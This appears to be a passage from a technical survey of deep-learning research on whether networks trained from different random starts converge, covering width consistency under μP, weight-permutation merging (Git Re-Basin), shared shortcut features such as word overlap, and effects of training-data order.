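Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested whether networks become more alike as they get wider. They used μP, the scaling that keeps feature learning from shrinking with width. Beyond a certain width, networks had almost the same loss throughout training and gave similar scores to the correct answer on individual test examples. Their internal features and attention patterns were also similar. The width they needed for this depended on the task:

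| Data | Width at which networks nearly agree | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet | About 512 | Four passes |
| Wikitext-103, text from Wikipedia | About 4,000 | One pass |

Developers use widths in this range. GPT-3, for example, has a width of 12,288. But on the harder tasks, narrow networks gradually diverged from wide ones, so longer training requires more width to maintain the same agreement. The results for one pass through Wikitext-103 therefore don't show that a model trained on trillions of tokens would be equally consistent.

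The variance between seeds was inversely proportional to width, so a network four times as wide had about a quarter of the variance. Averaging the outputs of four separately trained networks also cuts the variance to a quarter, but averaging enough narrow networks to remove their extra variance did not match one wide network. This agrees with what Duzgun and colleagues found when they joined narrow networks. Width therefore affected what a typical network learned as well as how much networks varied.

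Vyas and colleagues traced part of this difference to training speed. In simple lazy networks, reducing the width left more of the target in directions that train slowly. Strong feature learning can reduce this effect.

Repeating the data weakened the agreement. When the researchers trained on 200,000 images many times, even the widest networks differed in their training loss, although they performed nearly the same on new images. With 50,000 images and half the labels wrong, wide networks also differed substantially on new images, and some averaged groups of narrower networks did better than groups of wider ones.

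### Merging networks from different starts

Two networks with different weights can also compute the same function, because the order of units within a layer doesn't matter. Suppose a network computes σ(x₁) − σ(x₂), using its first unit for x₁ and its second for x₂. Another network computes the same function with the units swapped. Averaging their weights gives both units an outgoing weight of zero, so the merged network always outputs zero. If we reorder the units to match before averaging, the merged network computes the original function. A network with three layers of 512 units each has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent orderings.

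In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) developed ways to find a good ordering. The fastest compares only the weights, one layer at a time, and takes seconds to minutes. After reordering, separately trained MNIST networks could be merged without an increase in loss along the line between them. On CIFAR-10, a barrier remained between ResNet-20s of standard width, but it shrank with width and disappeared in sufficiently wide networks. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier by 67%.

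Ainsworth and colleagues could not connect networks from early in training this way, so the networks must have become easier to align as they learned. This fits the idea that training makes the random start matter less, and that width helps. The architecture alone doesn't guarantee that networks can be connected, because they also constructed good solutions that no reordering could connect. The barrier between narrow networks might mean only that the search missed a suitable ordering.

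Networks that merge successfully in pairs may not merge as a larger group. One method aligns each network with the average of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may have a high loss. The paper's alternative merges the networks in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one network remains, so eight networks take three rounds.

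### When every run learns the same bad feature

If runs that start from different random weights agree, those weights had little lasting effect. Runs agree more as width increases, which supports one part of the hypothesis about early structure. But the runs may agree because they all learned the same bad feature from the data. Two X-ray networks that both rely on the scanner mark could make identical predictions and merge perfectly.

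Hubinger gives the example of a network that learns to separate two classes that differ in both color and shape, so either property would be enough. In new images with the colors swapped, the network always classifies by color. Training is consistent, but this doesn't help a developer who wanted the network to learn shape.

The repeated runs of language models contain similar cases. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' models gave the wrong answer on the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary examples. If each model had an independent 16% chance of error on every example, there would almost certainly be no example that all 100 got wrong. Some of the 526 examples had questionable labels or required skills such as counting, but in others the two sentences being compared had many words in common, which suggests that the models shared the word-overlap shortcut. In the runs by van der Wal and colleagues, models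 with different seeds developed a strong preference for male words at about the same stage, between steps 100 and 1,000.

Early features may also have a lasting effect even when seeds agree. In the linear network with two pathways, blocking one early in training gives the other a lasting advantage. The equations contain no randomness, so every repetition gives the same result. In a very wide network, every seed could similarly follow nearly the same path, and an early change in the data could still redirect them all. Testing this requires changing what the networks learn first, as Harwani and Zheng did with random labels.

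The order of the training data can matter a great deal even when the random seed does not. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973, using 0.3% of all possible inputs. When the order changed randomly on every pass, accuracy on new inputs was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. With the same examples, two kinds of fixed ordering led to 99.5% accuracy within 659 passes, while another prevented learning. In the networks that generalized, the main frequency in the solution matched the structure of the ordering and was the same for every seed. Comparing only seeds would therefore have suggested low path dependence. Because the order stayed fixed throughout training, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the early steps.

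Different paths can also lead to the same features. *Same features, different encodings* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton) compared networks that grokked with networks that improved steadily on training and new examples together. On modular addition, MNIST and a physics task, both kinds of network learned the same features but differed by up to a factor of ten in how efficiently they encoded them.
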